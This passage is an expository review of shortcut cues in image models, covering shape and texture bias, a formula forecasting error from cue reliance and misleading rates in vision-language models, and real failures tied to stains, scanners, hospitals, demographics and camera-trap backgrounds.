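Changing a network's structure avoids the effects of augmentation. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) altered the max-pooling step of a trained ResNeXt-50, a CNN similar to ResNet-50. Max pooling slides a small window over a layer's responses and keeps the largest value in each window. With a dilation of 2, the window skips every other position, so its three-by-three values span a five-by-five area. Each later unit then receives information from a wider area, which should favor overall shape.

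The researchers left all the filters as they were and trained only the final classification layer, separately for each of six small datasets.

| Dataset | Standard pooling | Dilated pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| Surface textures | 46.6% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% |

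Accuracy rose slightly on two datasets and fell on four. Sawada and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift toward shape, which they would expect to lower accuracy on dogs and textures. They recommend the change only for datasets whose images look nearly the same after fine detail is smoothed away, since shape probably dominates in those datasets. Four of the six datasets meet their proposed cutoff, but accuracy fell on two of those four, sketches and anime faces.

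Shape bias was not measured on conflict images, so the shift toward shape is inferred from the accuracies. Another possible explanation for the accuracies is that the later filters had learned to work with the original pooling, and changing it gave them unfamiliar input. This might reduce accuracy most on dog breeds, because the dog photographs come from ImageNet, on which the filters had trained.

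The study doesn't test robustness either. Each time, the final layer was trained and tested on images from the same dataset, with no corruption or other shift between them. The results are about which datasets suit a modified network. They show that it is possible to remove the effects of new training images, but that changing the network's structure can have side effects of its own.

### What a clean test would need

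A clean test would compare networks that differ in their use of texture but have had equally varied training. Stylized-ImageNet has 1,000 categories and draws on 79,434 paintings, so one group of networks could train on a version that gives each category about 79 paintings of its own. A second group would train on images stylized with the same paintings chosen at random. The style of a stylized image would then indicate its label only in the first group. Both groups would also train on ordinary photographs, and the number of images, length of training and overall range of styles would match. If variety explains the benefit of stylized training, both groups should resist corruption about equally well. The match is imperfect, because the first group would see each category in fewer styles.

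The researchers would also have to confirm that the model's reliance on the cue had changed. The shape-bias score is not enough for this, because adversarial training can raise it without improving the use of shape. The score can also miss a change. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* examined a method that trains networks on images with conflicting cues, with the shape as the right answer. The change was not significant on the standard score ($p = 0.181$) but was significant on the test with separate shape and texture images ($p = 0.018$). A study that relied on the standard score could therefore conclude that its intervention had failed when it had worked, or the reverse.

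Average accuracy alone cannot show whether a gain in robustness came from the change in cue reliance. A network that stops relying on texture should improve mainly on images whose texture is damaged or misleading. It should do worse where the shift damages shape, or where texture identifies the object, as with some breeds of dog. Equal improvement on all images would suggest that the network had become better in general. If the change in cue reliance caused the gain, restoring the reliance on texture should bring back the old errors on the same images. That result would rule out many effects of longer training.

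Finally, the comparison needs several networks per condition. *BiasBed* (2023), a set of datasets and statistical tests for methods that reduce texture bias, found that some published methods were considerably unstable in training and that some did not significantly reduce the effect of the bias. A single network's success may therefore be due to its random seed.

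## Predicting failure from reliance and how often a cue misleads

Neither ranking models nor changing their cues tells a developer how often one model will fail in one particular place. For the fruit, that forecast was simple: if color misleads on 10% of the grocer's stock, a model that uses only color gets 10% wrong. Mohammad and Younis extend the idea to models that follow a cue only some of the time. Their method, Shift-Reliance Alignment, scores a model for a target setting as

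$$E_{\text{target}} = E_{\text{source}} + \sum_j R_j\,m_j$$

where $E_{\text{source}}$ is the model's error on familiar questions on which no cue misleads. The misleading rate $m_j$ is the share of target cases in which cue $j$ points to the wrong answer, and the reliance $R_j$ is the extra error the model makes in such cases.

### Where the formula comes from

With a single cue, the target questions fall into two groups. On a share $m$ of them the cue misleads and the model's error rate is $e_1$. On the rest its error rate is $e_0$. The overall error is then

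$$E = (1-m)\,e_0 + m\,e_1 = e_0 + m\,(e_1 - e_0)$$

Reliance is the difference $e_1 - e_0$, and source error estimates $e_0$. For the model that uses only color, $e_0$ is 0 and $e_1$ is 1, so its error equals the misleading rate.

This is arithmetic, and other researchers have derived similar results. *SpurLens* (2025) uses the same product of a rate and a gap to describe how multimodal models recognize objects less well without their usual surroundings. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that when the proportions of groups in the data change, the effect on error depends on the size of the change and how much the groups' error rates differ.

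The formula can forecast errors in the target only if the model has the same error rate on each type of question there as in the source, and if the effects of several cues add up. Reliance must also be measured as the harm a misleading cue causes, because a removal test can miss that harm, as it did for the fruit classifier that learned both rules.

The misleading rate matters when choosing between two models. In an invented example, model A has a source error of 0.05 and a reliance of 0.40, and model B has a source error of 0.11 and a reliance of 0.10.

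| Misleading rate | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Model A is better than model B until the misleading rate reaches 0.2, after which B is better. Any leaderboard that gives each model a single score will therefore rank the two wrongly at some misleading rates.

### Measuring reliance by erasing an object

Mohammad and Younis tested vision-language models on questions of the form "Is there a fork in the image?" One cue was scene context. For each type of object, they found the five others most strongly associated with it in COCO, a collection of labeled everyday photographs. The scene suggests the wrong answer if a fork is absent but at least two of the five objects associated with it are present.

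To measure reliance on this cue, they took 100 photographs, erased every instance of an object and filled the gap with plausible background. Suppose they erase the fork from a photograph of a table and leave the knife and spoon. A model that now reports a fork may be relying on the scene, but the edit may also have confused it, or it may say yes to everything. The researchers therefore asked about an unrelated absent object, such as a surfboard, in the same edited picture and subtracted:

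$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading case}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{control})$$

If a model gives the fork a probability of 35% and the surfboard 5%, its reliance is the difference, 0.30. A model that gives every object the same high probability has a reliance of zero.

To test written text, they pasted in a sentence denying that a visible object was there. The control sentence said that the object was there. A separate test used labels that named an absent object, and its control labels named the object that was present. The wording of the sentences affected the results enough that they averaged over four versions.

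An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of the 100 pictures. Dropping those pictures lowered average reliance from 0.27 to 0.23 but left the ranking of the models almost unchanged. In a check on two models, filling in patches of empty background changed the models' answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so the editing itself had little effect.

### Estimating the misleading rate

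A separate program estimates how often the cue misleads in the target images, without running any of the candidate models there. For text it reads the words in the picture. For scene context it judges whether the object in the question is missing. Such a program makes mistakes, so the researchers measured its error rates on labeled photographs and corrected for them:

$$m = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

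Here $q$ is the share of all questions it flags, $s$ is the share of truly misleading questions it flags, and $f$ is the share of the others it flags by mistake.

The correction works badly when $s$ and $f$ are close. On COCO they were 0.377 and 0.213, so a change of three percentage points in the share flagged moves the estimate by about 18 points. In six new COCO test sets, each with a true misleading rate of 0.80, the estimates ranged from 0.59 to 1.00.

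Calibrating the program took 1,200 labeled items on COCO and 650 on each of two other photo collections, OpenImages and Objects365. A developer with that many labels could instead test every candidate model on them. On OpenImages and Objects365, the model chosen by accuracy on 650 items from the test questions came within 0.4 points of the formula's choice. On COCO, choosing by accuracy on only 100 such items did better than using the formula. The formula's advantage is that one calibration works for many test sets from the same collection, even when their misleading rates differ.

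### Which models a cue misleads

Before choosing models with the whole formula, Mohammad and Younis checked whether reliance alone predicts failure on existing benchmarks. One benchmark, SCAM, consists of photographs of objects with a real sticker bearing a misleading word. The others test for hallucination, which here means reporting an object that is not in the picture. The table compares reliance with answer bias, a model's general tendency to say yes when asked about absent objects.

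| Failure | Models | Rank correlation with reliance | Rank correlation with answer bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by stickers (SCAM) | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Misled by stickers (SCAM) | 9 held out | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Hallucination on unedited COCO photographs | 18 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Hallucination on DASH-B | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Hallucination on DASH-B | 9 held out | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The researchers had not used the nine held-out models to design the method, and they fixed the sticker predictions before any model answered a question about the stickers. The 0.93 therefore comes from a real forecast. But with only nine models, its 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.00, and six of the models share an architecture.

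On DASH-B, a set of web images chosen because they cause hallucination, answer bias predicted failure better than reliance did. Once the researchers controlled for answer bias, reliance did not predict failure among the nine held-out models (a correlation of −0.03), though it still helped somewhat across all 30 models (0.47).

### Choosing a model in advance

In the main test, Mohammad and Younis recorded their predictions and then collected new images for which 80% of the questions were misleading. From 21 candidates, they chose the one with the lowest forecast error and compared it with the one with the lowest source error.

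| New images | Chosen by source error | Chosen by the formula | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 31.5% wrong | 19.9% wrong | 18.8% wrong |
| Objects365 | 29.3% wrong | 17.6% wrong | 17.1% wrong |
| COCO | 6.6% wrong | 6.4% wrong | 4.2% wrong |

On OpenImages and Objects365 combined, the formula cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on COCO, but the difference there was too small to distinguish from chance.

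The success on the eight test sets is narrower than their number suggests, because the formula switched from InternVL3-14B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all of them. Always choosing the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on the hardest part of POPE, a standard hallucination benchmark, would also have selected Qwen2.5-VL-7B. There is broader evidence from 87 earlier test sets. The formula and source error selected different models on 29 of them, and the formula's choice had the lower error on 27 of those 29. On the 78 earlier sets that don't come from POPE or SCAM, the formula's choice trailed the best candidate by 2.2 points on average, compared with 4.4 for the POPE rule and 4.6 for source error.

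The formula was much worse at predicting the error rate itself. On the new COCO images, it predicted that the 21 candidates would get 35.2% of the questions wrong on average, but they got only 7.7% wrong. The predictions were closer to the measured rates for OpenImages (31.1% predicted, 28.3% measured) and Objects365 (27.1% predicted, 25.4% measured), though some answers counted as errors may be correct answers to wrongly labeled questions. On the earlier test sets, after questions with doubtful labels were removed, the predictions were more than ten points too high for both collections.

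The COCO result contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. All 21 models correctly answered about 70% of COCO's misleading questions, compared with 31% on OpenImages and 35% to 41% on Objects365. The higher accuracy on COCO is odd because the researchers had measured reliance on edited COCO photographs. A scene with a fork erased probably suggests a fork more strongly than a scene that never had one, and leftover traces of the object may add to the effect.

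On the sticker photographs, reliance correctly predicted which models the stickers would mislead, but the models' source error was unrelated to how well they did on the same photographs without stickers. The formula chose a model with 16.3% error, while the best model had 11.5%.

### Turning the misleading rate up

Most benchmarks fix how often a cue misleads, so they can't show at what rate the best model changes. Mohammad and Younis built CueDial to vary this rate from 0 to 0.5. The benchmark has about 32,600 questions and stored answers from 40 models. At every rate, half the correct answers are "yes", so a model can't gain or lose just by saying yes more often.

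CueDial found a weakness in methods that choose a model by its confidence on the target images. When pasted text said a visible object was absent, models that followed the text still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images. Several confidence-based methods chose models more than 40 points worse than the best, while the formula's choices were within 3 points of it. With scene context as the cue, though, methods that ran every candidate on the target images did better than the formula on three of the four photo collections, even though the formula used the true misleading rate.

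CueDial can't test whether error rises linearly with the misleading rate, because drawing misleading questions at random from a fixed pool guarantees a linear rise on average.

### High reliance where the cue never misleads

If $m$ is zero, the formula predicts that reliance does no harm. Mohammad and Younis have 32 test sets that come close to this. They ask about random objects, and only about 2% of the questions mislead. InternVL3-14B relies on scene context far more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B does, by 0.21, but it was the better choice on these sets. It trailed the best candidate by 1.6 points on average, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B trailed by 4.5.

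*ColorBench* (2025) offers similar evidence for color. It compared vision-language models' accuracy on pictures before and after removing the color. Accuracy fell on most tasks, but most models improved on color illusions and on pictures of camouflaged things, where color tends to mislead.

The same idea implies that if a shortcut still works on a new dataset, accuracy there should be a poor guide to which models rely on it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked question-answering language models by their accuracy on five shifted datasets and by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. The two rankings had correlations of at least 0.75 for three datasets, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions.

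Shared shortcuts explain only part of this. A model trained on SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on the original data, which suggests that the shortcuts still work on SearchQA. But the same was true of TriviaQA, the dataset whose accuracy ranking agreed best with reliance. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual format of some datasets also affects the rankings.

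### Reliance on one cue and on another

A model that relies little on one cue may still rely heavily on another, so measuring one cue may not be enough. Across 18 models, reliance on scene context and reliance on text that denies an object's presence had a rank correlation of −0.34, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.20. The sample is too small to show that models relying more on one cue rely less on the other, but the result makes a strong positive correlation unlikely.

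Even two kinds of writing can act as different cues. Models' reliance on sentences denying that an object is present correlated at −0.50 with the effect of SCAM's stickers, which assert that one is. The form of the answer also matters. Models' reliance on misleading labels when naming the object in their own words was uncorrelated with their reliance when answering yes-or-no questions (−0.02).

Reducing reliance on one cue can also increase reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect, which Li and others documented in 2023. After retraining a model, a developer would therefore have to measure every important cue again, including those the retraining did not target.

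The formula adds the effects of separate cues. Mohammad and Younis tested whether the effects do add up, using pictures of birds with altered backgrounds, misleading text and misleading hints in the prompt. In 25 combinations of models and multiple cues, the actual loss of accuracy differed from the sum by 14 points on average. It was more than 10 points below the sum in 36% of cases and more than 10 points above it in 8%. The shortfalls arise partly because accuracy can't drop below zero, so two cues that each lower it by 60 points can't lower it by 120 together.

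### Forecasts from simulated shifts

Other researchers edit images to imitate the new setting, without measuring reliance separately. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to redraw a chest X-ray as if another scanner had taken it, or as if the patient were of the other sex. They compared how a classifier's performance changed on these images with how it changed on real ones.

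| Shift | Correlation between simulated and real change |
|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 |
| Both together | 0.95 |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 |

For the X-rays, ordinary edits such as sharpening or changing contrast reached at most about 0.47. The 0.93 is high partly because performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, which spreads the points into two groups. A stricter measure of rank agreement gave 0.49. In mammography, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated the losses.

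Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predicted how often a robot arm would succeed at grasping objects. They edited its camera images to show 12 changes, six of them to the color of the light or the table. They then measured the share of edited images that were far from the training images in the internal representation of the robot's control network. The predicted success rate is one minus that share. In more than 500 real trials, the predictions for two control networks had rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with actual success, and average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points.

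This method measures unfamiliarity, but it probably also reflects reliance indirectly. If a network ignores the color of the table, a blue table should barely change the network's internal representation. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses internal representations, and reports that their stability under changes in brightness, contrast and compression can predict the loss of accuracy in later tasks.

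### Extending the formula to color, texture and shape

Mohammad and Younis tested mainly scene context and written text as cues to whether an object was present, so applying their formula to color, texture or shape is an inference.

The closest direct evidence concerns color. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) trained networks to classify ships in pictures where the hull's tint matched the label 90% of the time, then used several methods to reduce reliance on the tint. They recolored the hulls and counted how often the networks' answers changed. Across 35 networks with this shortcut or one of two similar ones, the count correlated at −0.97 with accuracy on the group where the shortcut failed. The strength of the correlation is less surprising given that a recolored ship is nearly the same as a ship from that group. The result confirms that the approach works when the edit closely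 matches the shift, but the shortcuts were artificial.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that attempts to reduce reliance on natural color had weaker and less consistent effects than attempts to reduce reliance on small patches, because color covers the whole image and is hard to separate from the object. A change of answer after recoloring is not always a sign of error. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) recolored biomedical images and found that disagreement between a model's answers helped identify its mistakes for only one combination of model and dataset.

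The formula suggests that even strong reliance on texture would often add little to a classifier's error. Suppose a classifier's error rises by 60 percentage points when texture misleads, and 2% of the items in a furniture catalog have a misleading animal print. Texture would then add only 1.2 points to the classifier's error on the catalog.

Blur weakens an object's texture without making it resemble another object's. The misleading rate is therefore zero, and the formula predicts no extra errors, although classifiers do make them. A forecast for blurred photographs would instead need the drop in accuracy caused by removing texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* shows that this drop depends on how the texture is removed, so a developer couldn't simply add the drop for texture to the drop for shape.

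## Failures outside the laboratory that have been traced to a cue

When a model fails in practice, someone has to work backwards from the errors to the cue. This is hard because a new hospital may bring a different scanner, different dyes and sicker patients all at once. The evidence linking a failure to a cue can have three grades:

- Predicted: researchers measured the model's reliance on the cue first and observed the failure afterwards.
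- Confirmed: the failure came first, and an experiment then showed that the cue was responsible.
- Suspected: the cue is a plausible explanation, but nobody has isolated its effect.

No case below fully meets the criteria for the top grade, although one in pathology and one in chest X-rays come close. Nearly all the evidence comes from testing models on images collected in practice, and very little comes from systems in daily use.

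### Stains and scanners

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue stained with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), dyes that turn cell nuclei purple and most of the surrounding material pink. Laboratories apply the dyes differently and scanners reproduce the colors differently, so a slide's color depends on where it came from as well as on the disease.

In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), Chai, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumor and similar-looking growths. Six were pathology foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images, whose output goes into a small classifier for a particular diagnosis. The seventh was a ResNet-50 that had not been trained on such images. They trained the classifiers on slides stained at one British specialist hospital, then tested them on other slides from that hospital and on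 813 slides from a collection stained in 74 institutions, all digitized on the same brand of scanner.

| Model | Accuracy, one hospital | Accuracy, many institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Google Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The figures are averages over the 14 diagnoses. The change in stain may explain the losses, since the scanner stayed the same, but the second set of slides also came from different patients. Those slides were from the specialist hospital's archive, so many may have been difficult cases referred by other hospitals. Adding 121 slides from the wider collection to the training set significantly improved four of the seven models, but those slides introduced new patients as well as new stains. The grade for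 stain is therefore "suspected".

Chai and colleagues isolated the effect of the scanner more cleanly. They took eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained at the specialist hospital, and scanned the slides on three machines. They trained a separate classifier on each machine's images and tested all three on images from one of the machines. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and the ResNet-50 were noticeably less accurate when the training and test images came from different scanners, while TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate. The three training sets showed the same tissue with the same stain, so the scanner must have caused the difference.

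That is enough to grade the scanner as a confirmed cause, but scanners can differ in sharpness and contrast as well as color. Some evidence suggests that color was involved. The researchers had 30 hospitals stain neighboring slices of the same tumors, and the colors in the images grouped mainly by scanner, not by hospital.

An earlier experiment found an even larger scanner effect. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained networks to find dividing cells in breast tumors, using 200 cases and four scanners. The average F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with missed cells and false alarms, was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner. It was 0.325 when the training images came from a different scanner. A standard measure of the difference between two sets of images did not reflect this drop. The change of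 scanner is again a confirmed cause of the drop, and color is a suspected one.

Few studies separate color from the other differences between laboratories. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, note that evaluations rarely tie a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain. They propose altering the stain in an image toward measured reference conditions and recording how the model's performance changes. This would test the effect of stain color while keeping the patient, tissue and scanner the same.

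### The hospital's signature

A model can also learn to recognize which hospital an image came from, as the pneumonia network described earlier did. In pathology, this becomes a shortcut if, for example, one hospital contributes mostly images of cancer and another mostly images of healthy tissue.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on images of five cancers from five medical centers. A simple classifier using the output of the model Phikon-v2 identified the center 99.3% of the time and the cancer only 83% of the time.

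They also examined errors made by a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbors, the training images for which the foundation model gives the most similar output. For two of the cancers, all five centers had supplied images, so if the center didn't matter, 20% of the neighbors responsible for an error should have come from the same center as the misclassified image. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbors came from the same center.

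This ties the errors closely to the center, but the test images came from the same five centers as the training images, so it doesn't show a failure at a new hospital. It also doesn't show which differences between centers mattered. Color is still only a suspected cause of failure elsewhere.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by an overlapping group, comes closer to the top grade. It tested 20 foundation models on 28 types of tissue from 34 medical centers. All 20 had shortcomings, and models whose output reflected the center more strongly than the biology tended to generalize worse. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the models' output was enough to identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier had learned to associate a hospital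 with healthy tissue and labeled a clearly malignant sample from that hospital as normal with high confidence.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, turned this into something closer to a forecast. For each tissue image, they compared two distances in the model's output. One, $d_{\text{bio}}$, is the average distance to the five nearest images of the same kind of tissue from other hospitals. The other, $d_{\text{hosp}}$, is the average distance to the five nearest images of a different kind of tissue from the same hospital. Their score is

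$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{\text{hosp}} - d_{\text{bio}}}{d_{\text{hosp}} + d_{\text{bio}}}$$

Suppose a tumor image lies 0.2 from other hospitals' tumor images and 0.3 from its own hospital's healthy images. Its score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which means biology matters more than the hospital. If the distances were reversed, the score would be −0.2.

Across 20 foundation models tested on a set of breast cancer slides, the median score ranged from 0.20 for Virchow2 to −0.44 for Hibou-L. A simple classifier using either model's output distinguished tumor from normal tissue with at least 97% accuracy, so an ordinary test would hardly have shown a difference between the two models. But the hospital counted at least as much as biology in 13% of images for Virchow2 and in 99% for Hibou-L.

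Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on the models' output, strengthening the correlation between hospital and label until the two matched perfectly. Models with higher scores kept more of their accuracy, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.93 on hospitals represented in training and between 0.64 and 0.85 on new ones. The correlation is lower for new hospitals partly because accuracy there also depends on how well the classifier handles unfamiliar slides in general.

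Here the measurement comes before the classifier and its failure. The case still falls short of the top grade because the researchers created the link between hospital and diagnosis themselves. The score also describes how a foundation model arranges images, while reliance depends on how the classifier built on it uses that information. A simpler measurement, how easily a classifier could identify the hospital from a model's output, might have worked nearly as well, since its correlation with the score was −0.94.

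### Removing the signature

Kömen and colleagues standardized the stain color and also adjusted the models' output to reduce differences between centers. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reviews the preliminary version of their work, reports that even the two methods together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centers. Either the color correction was imperfect or the models also used other parts of the hospital signature, such as the thickness of the slices.

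Evidence is mixed on whether larger models and more training data solve the problem. According to the same review, models trained on more data tended to be more robust in Kömen's study, with a correlation of 0.69. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment with identical slides on different scanners, in which neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. The paper instead fine-tunes foundation models on matched images of the same tissue under several stains and scanners, which directly teaches them to ignore stain and scanner differences.

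### Skin photographs

Differences in lighting and cameras also change the color of skin lesions in photographs. Catarina Barata and colleagues compared four color constancy methods for preprocessing a melanoma classifier's images. According to *Issues in Melanoma Detection*, the methods increased both sensitivity (the share of melanomas the classifier caught) and specificity (the share of harmless lesions it cleared). Shades of Gray, a compromise between the gray-world and brightest-spot rules, performed best.

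The finding that color variation lowered the classifier's accuracy is graded as confirmed because it comes from an experiment on the suspected cue. But the problem was uncorrected lighting, not reliance on the wrong cue. The summary also doesn't report a failure at a new clinic that correcting for the light then fixed.

The ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions are a clearer example of a cue that a melanoma classifier should ignore. Winkler and colleagues tested a classifier on moles with these marks. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the classifier rated several benign moles as more dangerous when there was ink next to them, and its specificity fell significantly. This case is graded as confirmed, although the study tested the classifier and did not record patients it had misdiagnosed.

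The study that cites this result kept photographs with ink in its own data. Its network had to distinguish invasive melanomas from those still confined to the outer layer of skin. Every lesion needed surgery, so ink was less likely to separate the two groups, though the researchers acknowledge that doctors might still outline thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often. Ink could therefore be a much stronger shortcut in some diagnostic tasks than in others.

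### Hospitals and image markings in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well pneumonia networks transfer between hospital systems. A network in the study learned to recognize hospitals. The best-known detail is the metal token on some scans, but the token is only a suspected cause of the errors, because a network can recognize a token without basing its diagnosis on it.

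During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected people from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt models of this kind and found that they generalized poorly and owed most of their performance to shortcuts (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). Because the team built and trained the models as earlier studies had, the reliance on differences between sources is reasonably well confirmed, but the share of errors due to any one marking on the X-rays is not.

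### Demographic information and unfair errors

A network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays also picks up information about a patient's age, sex and race. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether this information predicts which groups the network will fail on. They trained 3,456 models on four diagnostic tasks, using X-rays from a Boston hospital. They measured how much demographic information each model had encoded by freezing the model and training a simple classifier to predict a patient's group from its internal features.

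They then compared how often each model missed disease in different groups. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was as large as 30 percentage points. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 for the reported combinations of disease and group.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. In five of 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Across 42 comparisons, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps on average than the models chosen for their fairness in Boston.

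One model trained on a California collection wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate in California. In Boston, that error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men.

Among cases with naturally occurring data, this one comes closest to the top grade, because the measurement uses only the original hospital's data and the unfair errors appear elsewhere. However, it measures encoding, and Yang and colleagues point out that a model may encode a patient's race without using it for the diagnosis. They also have some evidence that models use demographic information, since training methods designed to remove it produced the smallest average gaps in new settings. Their extremely small p-values seem to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 results, so they exaggerate how certain the finding is.

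*Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering chest X-rays and brain scans to disguise demographic information made the models' performance fairer. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that, across five datasets, a newer model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. The model also encoded far more demographic information than radiologists could detect, but that alone doesn't show that the information caused the missed diagnoses.

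Removing demographic information isn't always right. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a designer might want a model to take it into account.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest and tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others. They also trained a version on pictures cropped to a box around the animal.

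| Input | Errors at familiar sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The cropping test only partly supports the usual explanation, that the network learned to associate species with particular backgrounds. Removing most of the background halved the gap between familiar and new sites, from 22 percentage points to 11, but errors were still more than twice as common at new sites as at familiar ones. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes it easier to recognize anywhere, so the removal of the background may not explain all of the reduction.

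The mix of species was similar overall at familiar and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the loss. The cameras, their angles and the lighting differed too. Some cameras used infrared light at night and others a white flash. Background is therefore graded as a suspected cause, although *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents it as an established explanation.

Later systems have transferred much better. The same paper describes work in Gabon by Whytock and colleagues, whose model was 90% accurate on 23,868 pictures from 227 camera stations that were not used in training. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tested DeepFaune-SSA, which finds the animal and then classifies a cropped picture of it. Accuracy was 91.3% in a Namibian desert, 89.4% on a Kenyan savanna and 89.7% in a Malawian woodland, although none of the three collections had supplied training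 images.

The paper suggests that the model does not depend on the background of any one habitat. The similar results make this a reasonable inference, but no experiment changed the background while keeping the animal the same. Two single-stage detectors trained on the same regional data were only about 55% accurate, largely because they missed the animal in roughly a quarter of the pictures. Missed animals were therefore a bigger problem for them than any false association between a species and its habitat.

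*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) also reports substantial losses in performance over time at fixed sites. Seasons and habitat changes alter both the animals' appearance and the background, so these losses don't show reliance on any single cue either.

### Texture and shape in the field

Although texture and shape receive attention in laboratory tests, there is little evidence tying a failure in the field to either cue. Such failures might be found in driving, factory inspection or security cameras, but knowing that a system missed an object isn't enough to identify which cue failed. A car's vision system might miss a white truck because the truck is similar in color to the sky or because its outline is partly hidden. Investigators would have to run the same model on edited versions of the footage to distinguish these causes.

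*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested X-ray collections using networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness. If such a network can distinguish infected from uninfected patients, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both possible shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Sharpness affects fine detail, so it overlaps with texture. A model trained on COVIDx need not have used either shortcut, so their role in any failure is only suspected.

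Shape may be involved in some of DeepFaune-SSA's mistakes. The model most often confused animals with similar shapes, such as impala and common duiker, often in infrared pictures taken at night. Infrared removes the coat's normal colors, which could make a model rely more on shape. But night pictures can also be blurred or poorly lit, so this is again only a suspicion.

### When a suspect cue did no harm

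A model can encode a suspect cue without failing when that cue changes. In Chai's study, UNI-v2's outputs for each diagnosis formed separate groups for the three scanners, yet its accuracy remained high whichever scanner supplied the training images. The diagnoses were still easy to separate, and nothing in the training data linked scanner to diagnosis, because each training set came from only one scanner.

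Whether a change counts as a failure can depend on how performance is measured. In the experiment with identical slides that *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites, changing the scanner left the models' ability to rank cases by risk largely intact but altered their predicted probabilities. If every probability rose by ten percentage points, for example, the ranking would stay the same, but a clinic that orders further tests above 50% would order them for more patients.

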